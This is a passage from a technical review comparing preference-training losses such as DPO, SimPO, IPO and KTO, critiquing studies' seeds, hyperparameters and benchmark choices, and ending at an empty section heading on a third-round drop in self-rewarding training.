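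A run's seed normally determines the order in which the model sees its training data. OXRL did not pass the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds were often identical. For example, DPO at 1.5B parameters scored exactly 51.18% in three runs.

Li found the bug, fixed it and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three working seeds each. The order of the methods stayed the same, but DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. For both methods, the original score was higher than all three new ones. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so the zero spread reported at 7B comes from the bug and can't be used to judge how stable that ranking is.

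The bug also casts some doubt on the 20-way comparison. For twelve of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, which suggests that the five runs were identical too. Yet the paper reports a spread in accuracy of at least 0.6 points for every method. Identical models should score the same when they always choose the most likely token, as they did here. The source of part of that spread is therefore unclear, and the significance tests depend on the spread.

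### SimPO's settings

SimPO's poor results on small models probably owe a lot to its settings. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\gamma$ is a target margin. DPO adds up log-ratios over a whole response, while SimPO takes an average over its tokens. The averages are much smaller numbers, so SimPO needs a much larger $\beta$, usually 2.0 to 2.5.

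The appendix to Li's paper lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO, with the same $\beta$ for DPO. These settings differ from SimPO's published defaults, although Li says that the DPO variants used their published default settings.

The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ shows how unusual the setting is. It is the gap in average log-probability that a pair must reach before $\beta(a_w - a_l)$ equals the target margin. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the ratio is 0.5, so tokens in the chosen response must be about 1.6 times as likely, on average, as those in the rejected one. With Li's values, the ratio is 5, and the chosen response's tokens must be about 150 times as likely. Two responses that one model wrote to the same maths problem would rarely differ by that much.

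As a result, training updates the model almost as strongly on pairs it already ranks correctly as on pairs it ranks wrongly. The strength of each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta(a_w - a_l))$. With the usual settings, this factor is 0.50 when the gap $a_w - a_l$ is +0.5 and 0.88 when it is −0.5. With Li's settings, the two values are 0.61 and 0.63, so training keeps pushing apart responses that it has already separated.

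Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *ξ-DPO* that a high $\gamma/\beta$ ratio can greatly lower a model's win rate. They trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on pairs whose responses differed little in reward, keeping $\beta$ at 2. The win rate was 3.2% with $\gamma = 6$, a ratio of 3, and 49.5% with $\gamma = 1$, a ratio of 0.5. Li used a different model and task, but an even higher ratio.

SimPO's last place at 1.5B therefore applies only to an extreme $\beta$, as does the one significant difference in the 20-way comparison. With a normal $\beta$, SimPO might do as well as DPO on small models, and then there would be no reversal to explain. Its 7B score could also rise or fall, so only new runs can settle the ranking. The other methods have a milder version of the same problem, because Li used one learning rate and one $\beta$ at every size. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter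 Landscape*, found that DPO needs tuning for each model.

### Answer format and LoRA

SimPO ranks first at 7B on the main scores, which count an answer only if it is in the required format. Li also reports scores with flexible extraction, which accepts a number in other formats, and there DPO leads with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and SFT (80.3%). Even with strict marking, SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is within sampling error for 1,319 problems.

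SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points above its flexible score. Flexible extraction normally takes the last number in a response, so the gap suggests that the model often gave its answer and then kept writing. Li takes the higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting, but a response that ends with a correct, well-formatted answer should pass both checks.

Answer format affects scores even more at 3B. The untrained model scored 10.7% with strict marking and 62.9% with flexible extraction, so it solved most problems but usually presented the answer in the wrong form. In the original runs, SFT and DPO raised the strict score but lowered the flexible score, to 44.3% and 42.9% respectively. SimPO lowered both. The main table uses strict scores, so it shows SFT and DPO as improvements despite the drop in flexible scores.

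This also weakens Li's conclusion that model size caused the reversal. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, while the smaller models in the main comparison had all their weights trained. Li based this conclusion on repeating three of the 3B runs with LoRA, which hardly changed the scores. However, the 3B scores mostly measure formatting, and SimPO did badly at 3B with either kind of training, so the test cannot show how LoRA affects a 7B model that already formats its answers well.

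Li also attributes the 68-point gap between the DPO-trained 3B and 7B models to scale, but the untrained models already differ by 65 points. The learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is low for LoRA, which may be why SFT improved the 7B model by only 0.6 points.

### From GSM8K to MATH

Li tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder, competition-style problems. On GSM8K, these models' scores spanned 19.3 points, with SGRPO highest and SimPO lowest. On MATH, they all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. SimPO rose to second place and SGRPO fell to fourth, but the 0.54-point range is well within sampling error, so the order isn't meaningful.

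The 19.3-point gap overstates how much preference losses differ, even on GSM8K, because it is between a reinforcement-learning method and SimPO, which had unusual settings. DPO, IPO and KTO scored within 3.2 points of one another.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. A simpler description also fits the results, which is that training on GSM8K had little effect on other tasks. On three general benchmarks of reasoning and common sense, every trained 1.5B model averaged within 0.3 points of the untrained one. Testing whether the algorithms differ on harder mathematics would require training on it.

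The study covers one model family and has no chat benchmark, so its results do not directly contradict those on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. It is also cheap to repeat, since the runs and evaluations took about 235 GPU-hours in total, which Li prices at roughly $705.

### Saeidi and colleagues: one setting per method

In *Insights into Alignment* (2024), which appeared at a student workshop in 2025, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks. CPO resembles DPO but drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback from three starting points: the base model, an SFT checkpoint and the instruct model.

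Their tables do not fully support their conclusion that KTO consistently does best. On MT-Bench, starting from the instruct model, IPO scored 7.60, while KTO and DPO both scored 7.51. On MMLU, starting from the base model, KTO had the lowest score of the four methods. KTO had the best average on reasoning tasks when starting from the instruct model, at 70.6%, but DPO was only 0.3 points behind.

Which methods worked depended on whether the model had first undergone SFT. Without SFT, DPO and IPO scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. All four methods did best on MT-Bench when trained on 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 available pairs. A comparison on the full set may therefore rank methods by how well they withstand too much training.

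Li criticises the study for using only one seed and not correcting for multiple comparisons. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) add that the study kept $\beta$ fixed and tested only one model size.

### Studies that tune every method

Using the same hyperparameters for every method can be unfair, because values that suit one loss can make another perform much worse, as probably happened with SimPO. The alternative is to give each method the same tuning budget.

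In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs. After talking to the researchers behind the methods, they chose three settings to vary for each algorithm and tried three values of each, giving 27 combinations per algorithm. All the runs started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, which brings it close to automated preference optimisation.

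A larger Gemma model then compared each trained model with its SFT checkpoint. On summarising Reddit posts, GRPO won 75% of comparisons, and DPO and IPO each won 69%. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO won 69% and GRPO 68%, but IPO won only 51%. Spangher and colleagues nevertheless list IPO among the consistently best algorithms. KTO, which Saeidi and colleagues favoured, had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points lower than DPO's on both tasks.

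With only 200 prompts, a gap of less than about 9 points between two win rates could plausibly be due to chance, so the order among the leaders is uncertain. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. IPO's 18-point drop from one task to the other is too large to dismiss for these reasons. The benchmark did not include SimPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses, each with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They classified the losses as pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) push the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately.

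There was no clear winner with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. If the grouping were irrelevant, the four pairwise losses would take the top four places with a probability of 1/70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. The same separation appeared with Mistral-7B.

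Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste part of the model's capacity. A pointwise loss, unlike a pairwise one, can keep improving by moving all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which does not help the model rank the responses. If so, the choice of loss would matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and does poorly with either loss on very hard ones.

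Differences within the pairwise group were small. SimPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, where each score had a margin of error of nearly 2 points. The training procedure mattered more. ORPO normally combines SFT and preference training in one stage, which gave it an LC win rate of 14.8%. With a separate SFT stage first, it reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Adding a $\beta$ to ASFT, which originally had none, raised its LC win rate by 8.3 points.

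In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared training methods at both their best and less favourable settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that averages over tokens as SimPO does, and scored the responses with a reward model. At their best settings the methods were nearly equal, with DPO's responses beating SimPO's on 47.5% of prompts. When they compared runs at the 75th percentile of each method's results, DPO's share fell to 44.3%. SimPO's performance therefore dropped less than DPO's when the settings were not ideal.

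Ahrabian and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, so their finding of robustness does not cover the value of 0.1 used in OXRL. A percentile also depends on which settings the researchers include, and a few very poor choices of $\beta$ for DPO would make DPO look less robust. SimPO had an advantage in the comparison of best results because its grid had 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, while DPO's had five values of $\beta$.

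### Where the comparisons agree

The table shows how far each method was ahead of (+) or behind (−) DPO. The benchmarks use different units, so only the signs and rough sizes are comparable.

| Study | Model and test | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct, MT-Bench (out of 10) | +0.09 | 0.00 | – |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, summaries | 0 | −12 | – |
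| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, helpfulness and harmlessness | −18 | −10 | – |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | +0.1 | – | +2.5 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | +3.2 | +2.1 | −10.4 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | −2.5 | −3.6 | +2.0 |

None of the three alternatives beats DPO in every row where it appears, and all the large differences favour DPO. This agreement carries some weight because the studies used different models, data and tuning. The finding applies best to training on a fixed set of pairs, which most of the studies tested. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to methods that generate new pairs during training.

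### How proponents of new losses respond

One reply is that a loss can be useful because it is easier to tune, even if its best result is no better. Few developers can run a search as large as that of Ahrabian and colleagues, which took about 86,000 GPU-hours. On this view, their finding that SimPO does well across many settings is a stronger argument for it than a slightly higher best score.

The main advantage claimed for several newer losses is that they are easy to tune. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* distinguishes methods that reduce sensitivity to settings, such as $\beta$-DPO, from those that try to eliminate it. $\beta$-DPO adjusts $\beta$ during training according to the quality of the pairs. Fan and colleagues argue that SimPO is hard to tune because the right $\gamma$ depends on how far apart the responses in a dataset are. Their ξ-DPO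 replaces $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with a single target, which developers can set before training from the gaps between responses. Choosing the target still takes some judgement, since Fan and colleagues recommend the 90th to 95th percentile of those gaps for some datasets and the 97th to 99.9th for others.

Other researchers test a new loss by keeping everything else the same. In one of their tests of HyPO, Yuan, Yu and colleagues trained it and DPO from the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint with identical settings, which they took from an established DPO recipe. They also gave HyPO the ordinary reference model instead of a better one. This isolates the effect of the loss, and the borrowed settings are more likely to favour DPO than HyPO. The test does not show which method would perform better if each had its own best settings.

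Papers still differ in how fairly they treat the DPO baseline. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests 12 configurations of its new loss against one fixed set of DPO responses, all with a single seed. It states that its confidence intervals do not account for choosing among configurations. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) treats the baseline more carefully. It selects DPO's settings by win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, not AlpacaEval test scores, and shows the spread of DPO's results around their mean. Several of its alternative configurations still beat the baselines on all three models, Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3-8B.

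## Sweeps over model size, family and hyperparameters

Varying the settings and the model while keeping the loss fixed shows how much scores can change under the same method. Mahadik and colleagues ran such a study of DPO, published in October 2026, using about 11,800 GPU-hours.

The sweep covered Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models. Each model went through the same SFT and then one pass of DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs released with Olmo 3. The only settings varied were the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, and $\beta$, the constant in the DPO loss. Up to a constant factor, the strength of a pair's update is $\sigma(-\beta(d_w - d_l))$, where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the log-ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when $\beta(d_w - d_l)$ reaches 1, which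 takes a difference of 100 between the log-ratios with $\beta = 0.01$ but only 25 with $\beta = 0.04$. Training with a smaller $\beta$ therefore keeps separating the responses for longer, and the model tends to end up further from its starting checkpoint.

Every model was trained with the same nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Each Qwen3 model was also trained with one to nine extra combinations. Four of the eleven benchmarks test chat: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating based on comparisons with models from Chatbot Arena. The other seven, including GSM8K, have answers that a program can check. Two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, judged the chat responses separately. The results below use the Qwen judge unless stated otherwise.

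### How much the settings matter

On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, while DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points. The worst settings left the model below that checkpoint, which had no preference training. If the 176-point gain came from the best setting, the worst setting left the model about 119 points below the checkpoint, and it would lose two out of three comparisons with it. SimPO's 31-point Elo lead over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is about a tenth of the 295-point range.

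An older experiment shows the same pattern. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried six settings of a length-normalised DPO on an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7 across their benchmarks. The results ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, a spread of 10.5 points, and only two of the six settings beat the checkpoint, the better one by 1.6 points.

The full range of results across settings overstates the practical danger, because nobody who had seen them would keep the worst setting. But a baseline trained once, at a setting borrowed from another paper, could fall anywhere in that range. Sensitivity to hyperparameters also depends on the task. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used DPO to teach models to recognise paraphrases, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect one as the rejected response.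 Changing the learning rate and $\beta$ made only a modest difference. A model has much less room to drift when a task has two possible answers than it does in open conversation.

### Which score to tune on

To combine benchmarks with different units, Mahadik and colleagues converted each score into standard deviations above or below the average setting, then averaged the results over a group of benchmarks. If a setting's average is $Z$, its normalised regret is

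$$\frac{Z_{\max} - Z}{Z_{\max} - Z_{\min}}$$

where $Z_{\max}$ and $Z_{\min}$ belong to the best and worst settings on that model. Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. For example, if the best averages 1.2, the worst −1.3 and the chosen setting 0.7, the regret is 0.2. Regret gives a setting's place within the range and not the size of the range, so a high value matters little if all the settings perform alike.

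The study also uses Spearman's rank correlation, this time to compare two rankings of settings rather than models. With nine settings, the correlation must be about 0.7 or stronger, whether positive or negative, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Choosing a setting by validation loss, the DPO loss on pairs kept out of training, takes the least compute but worked badly. The settings with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed-answer ones. On the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. One problem is that the loss depends directly on $\beta$. If the log-ratios of two responses differ by 20, the loss is 0.60 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.37 with $\beta = 0.04$, even if the models write identical text. The loss was still unreliable when comparing only runs with the same $\beta$, as the correlation between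 low loss and overall score ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

Another candidate predictor of the overall score is how often the trained model ranks its training pairs correctly. Among runs with the same $\beta$, this accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the score on the two smallest models (0.95 and 1.00) but not on the three larger ones (−0.40 to 0.11). Checking it only on a small model would have made it look more reliable than it is.

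Benchmarks are a better guide, though they differ in how well they agree:

| Qwen3 size | Average correlation among chat benchmarks | Average correlation among fixed-answer benchmarks | Correlation between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

The chat benchmarks mostly rank the settings in a similar order, while the rankings from the fixed-answer benchmarks hardly agree. Some disagreement is natural when one test measures arithmetic and another common sense, but a setting chosen on one fixed-answer benchmark may be poor for the others.

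A single judge scored all four chat benchmarks and no people voted, so agreement among the benchmarks does not show that they are right. The second judge provides only a partial check, because both judges could share a bias, such as a preference for long responses. For models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the two judges' overall chat rankings had correlations of at least 0.90. They agreed less on single benchmarks, with a correlation of only 0.45 on MT-Bench at 14B. At 0.6B the overall correlation was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine settings, so the "best" setting for that model depends on the judge. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that its responses may be too alike for the judges to tell apart.

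### Transfer between sizes and datasets

The next table gives the best learning rate for each Qwen3 model, in units of 10⁻⁶. The last two columns give the regret over all eleven benchmarks when the best of the nine shared settings on one dataset is used on the other.

| Qwen3 size | Best rate for chat | Best rate for fixed answers | Regret, Olmo 3 pairs to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Olmo 3 pairs |
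|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 0.4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For chat, the best learning rate tested on the smallest model was 20 times the best rate on the three largest. The true optimum may lie outside the tested range, because several of the best settings were at its edge and the two smallest models were not tested at rates below 10⁻⁶. The nine shared settings ranked similarly on the two smallest models (correlation 0.70) and fairly similarly among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but all six correlations between a small and a large model were negative.

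A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with $\beta = 0.01$ had the best overall score of the nine combinations on both the 0.6B and 1.7B models. On the 4B model it was almost the worst choice, with a regret of 0.997, yet on the 8B model its regret was only 0.287. Closeness in size therefore did not predict whether a setting would transfer. Some of this irregularity may be due to chance, because Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with one seed.

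Changing the dataset had an even larger effect. On the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings for each dataset was the worst for the other. This may be due to run length as well as the content of the pairs. One pass took 469 updates on UltraFeedback and 2,031 on the Olmo 3 pairs, so a high learning rate may partly make up for the shorter run. On every model, the best setting for UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate available.

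The choice of learning rate can reverse the result of a comparison between datasets. Lambert and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on each of two mixtures of preference pairs. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the first mixture averaged 72.7 and the second 71.1, but at 2 × 10⁻⁷ the first averaged 71.2 and the second 74.4. A researcher who had tried only the higher rate would have kept the wrong mixture. The same risk applies whenever researchers train on self-made pairs and on UltraFeedback with identical settings, as Xiang and colleagues appear to have done in their tests of SSO.

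Running a short trial on the target model is a safer way to choose settings than borrowing them from a neighbouring model. The overall ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. On the 4B model, the setting that led at that point also finished first. In simulations, search methods that learn from earlier trials beat random search when the budget was large, but no method had a detectable advantage when there was time for only about two full runs.

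### How one shared setting distorts a multi-model test

Using the same learning rate at every model size can make one method's advantage over another appear to grow with scale, even if the two perform equally well when each is tuned at each size. This can happen if the best learning rate falls faster with size for one method than for the other. The two methods tie on a small model at a rate that suits both, but that rate is too high for the first method on a larger model, so the second appears better. The change of ranking at 7 billion parameters in Li's study could have arisen this way, since the study used one learning rate and one $\beta$ at every size.

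The distortion can also favour a method on one model and penalise it on another, making the method look inconsistent. Testing a method on four models with one shared setting is therefore weaker evidence, for or against it, than tuning separately for each model. How often the distortion has this effect is unknown. Mahadik and colleagues tested only the DPO loss, so their results do not show whether the best settings for SimPO or IPO change in the same way.

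Developers still use the same hyperparameters for models of different sizes. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on their own responses. Each model wrote four responses per prompt, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored them, and the developers paired the best with the worst. They built separate pairs for the two models but used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and $\beta = 0.5$ for both. That $\beta$ is 50 times the value that produced the best overall score for every Qwen3 model in Mahadik and colleagues' main experiment. The training data and models differ too much to say that either choice is wrong, but there is clearly no common default.

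### Llama and Qwen3 under the same settings

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine-setting grid on Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For chat, the best learning rate fell from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ as size increased. It also fell overall with size in Qwen3. The largest Llama model comes from a different release, so size may not be the only cause.

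The overall rankings of the settings had a correlation of 0.67 between Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 1B, −0.67 between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3B, and −0.40 between the two 8B models. Because each correlation is based on only nine settings, none is clearly different from zero. These results give no support for copying a setting from one family to the other, though they do not establish that opposite settings work best for the two families.

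On Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 ranked the settings differently from the other three chat benchmarks. Its correlations with them were −0.17 to −0.42, while their correlations with one another were 0.87 to 0.95. On the two smaller Llama models, its rankings were similar to theirs. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is AlpacaEval 2's one-token verdict, which the judge gives without writing any reasoning. Another possible cause is its length correction, which the other three benchmarks lack. Tuning a Llama model on AlpacaEval 2 alone could therefore lead to a setting that ranks poorly on the other benchmarks.

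### When a training signal helps only some models

Tuning cannot remove every difference between families. One example comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which a program normally rewards correct answers. Some researchers gave rewards at random instead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

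The review sets out three competing explanations for Qwen's gains. The first is that a detail of the training algorithm may amplify Qwen's existing tendency towards code-like reasoning. The second is that the test problems may have been in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that stronger models gain in general, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the others.

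Other experiments narrow down when the effect occurs:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards improved Qwen's base model, left its instruct version at about the same level and eventually harmed Llama. The base model had not learned the conversation format, so its starting score was probably too low and part of its gain may be a matter of format.
- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) rewarded incorrect answers. Qwen3-8B still improved substantially, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed at a low level.
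- *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reproduced Qwen's gain with a narrow set of mathematics prompts. Similar training on an OLMo model made its GSM8K score collapse.
- *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared two families and found that correct rewards always worked best. Rewards that a model produced itself, for example by majority vote among its answers, consistently did worse than external ones. Models tolerated bad rewards on tasks that suited them from the start.

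Even models within the same family can respond differently to the same training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model, separated by only 5 billion tokens of training, on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the outcomes differed. Sun and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about preference pairs with their two-stage explanation of on-policy data, which they also tested on Qwen and Pythia.

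The random-reward results may not carry over directly to DPO. If the labels on a pair are random, the two possible orders cancel out on average and give DPO no consistent direction. The results still show that an improvement on Qwen in mathematics does not prove that the training signal was informative. Researchers using self-labelled pairs could check this by training another model on the same pairs with shuffled labels, and by including a second model family.

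### Models above 14 billion parameters

The largest run with a clear before-and-after comparison is the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, released in January 2025. Its preference data combined responses from the project's SFT models and from other models, and GPT-4o annotated them. DPO raised the model's LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.4% to 49.8%, a gain of about 142 Elo points. Lambert and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8B model to 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70B and 405B models, but cost limited their hyperparameter tuning at the largest size.

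Across the five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following that cover all three sizes, DPO's average gain was 3.4 points at 8B, 2.4 at 70B and 0.7 at 405B. Almost all of this decline comes from the MATH benchmark. Without it, the gains are 1.7, 0.9 and 1.8 points, with no trend. The only baseline is the SFT checkpoint, so these runs show that DPO still works on a very large model, but not that one way of making preference pairs beats another.

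Trials with a rival method appear to stop at about 70 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues' original self-rewarding run was that large, but it compared the method only with SFT and with a version that had no rejected responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, later used self-rewarding as the baseline for a method of their own. They found that a model's best and worst responses become more alike as it improves, which leaves less for DPO to learn. Their method takes the rejected response from the original SFT model if that response scores lower. It takes the chosen one from a briefly trained next version if that one scores higher. To equalise computation, they gave it two rounds and ordinary self-rewarding four. The table shows LC win rates after the last round:

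| Model | SFT | Self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding | Lead over self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0.0 points (2 Elo) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% | 8.0 points (77 Elo) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% | 3.1 points (23 Elo) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% | 12.5 points (110 Elo) |
| Mistral-7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% | 5.1 points (44 Elo) |

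This is a rare test of one automated method on small and large models from nearly the same family. Ordinary self-rewarding barely improved the 3B Llama model but worked well on the 8B and 70B models, which suggests that a model needs some minimum ability before it can supply its own labels. The benefit shows no sign of growing beyond that point, since the gain over SFT was 166 Elo points at 8B and 138 at 70B.

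The Mistral result conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' re-implementation, in which self-rewarding did not change the LC win rate of an SFT-only Mistral-7B. The two groups used different training data. Wang and colleagues first taught their models to judge, using 1,871 examples that GPT-4o had helped filter, which may have improved the labels.

At 70B, the new method's lead on Arena-Hard is only 1.2 points, which is within sampling error. Wang and colleagues report a single DPO setting, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and $\beta = 0.1$. The lead could therefore be smaller at 70B than at 8B because of the model's size, because the setting suited the 8B model better, or by chance.

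Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a slightly larger test in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, training Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The model generates six versions of the next step and compares them with one another, instead of scoring whole solutions. The best and worst steps form a preference pair, and the model continues from the best. OpenAI's o1 helped to write the initial examples of judging.

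After three rounds of DPO, the new method averaged 55.7% on six mathematics benchmarks at 7B, compared with 53.1% for ordinary self-rewarding. At 72B, the scores were 60.6% and 55.8%. Most of the lead at 72B came from two very small tests, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40, which each have the same weight in the average as the other benchmarks. The new method solved nine more of those 70 problems than ordinary self-rewarding. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead was smaller at 72B (0.9 points) than at 7B (1.5 points).

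## Repeated training rounds and lost capabilities

Most trials of automated methods stop after one to three rounds, but a developer could run the methods for much longer because they need no new human labels. Developers therefore need to know whether scores keep rising and whether the model loses any capabilities that a win rate does not measure.

### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version of self-rewarding in which the reward for a response is the model's own log-probability, $\log p_t(y)$. A response that the model would seldom write therefore always scores low, whereas in the original method, which used a scoring prompt, the model can give such a response a high score.

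Each round trains the model to raise this reward without moving too far from the previous round's model. If training were exact, the new model would be

$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\beta$ is 1. Each round squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, so the more likely response rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, even if the other response is better.

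Fu and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty by $\kappa$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is always 10%, $\kappa$ is 10. They first prove that a single round can fail when the starting value, $\kappa_0$, is large compared with the number of training pairs, $n$. In the worst case, the most likely response still has at most half the probability on a share of prompts that is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. This bound leaves out a term for the number of models that training can choose among. The threshold of one half matters because picking the most likely token at each step is guaranteed to find the most likely response only when that response has more than half the probability.

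Their main theorem covers $T$ rounds. The share of prompts on which the top response has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of order

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{r^{\,T-1}}}, \qquad r = 1 + \sqrt{nc}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. Both must be above zero. The theorem also requires a small $\beta$, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ at most, and assumes that the model being trained is able to represent the exact solution.

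Only $B_T$ depends on the starting model, and it shrinks with every round. With 10,000 pairs and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, and that this explains why self-rewarding works.

The result is weaker than it sounds because, under their definitions, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Since $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so $B_T$ is at most $A$. The theorem also concerns confidence, not quality. Like the guarantee for Direct Nash Optimization, it does not imply that people will prefer the final model or that it will score higher on benchmarks.

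An older experiment fits the idea that repeated training mostly makes a model more confident in answers it could already give. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) looked at problems that a model failed on its first try after one round of self-improvement but solved after later rounds. Given enough tries, the first-round model also solved nearly all of them. The later rounds had mainly made the model better at selecting a correct answer and hardly taught it to solve new problems.

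### The third-round drop

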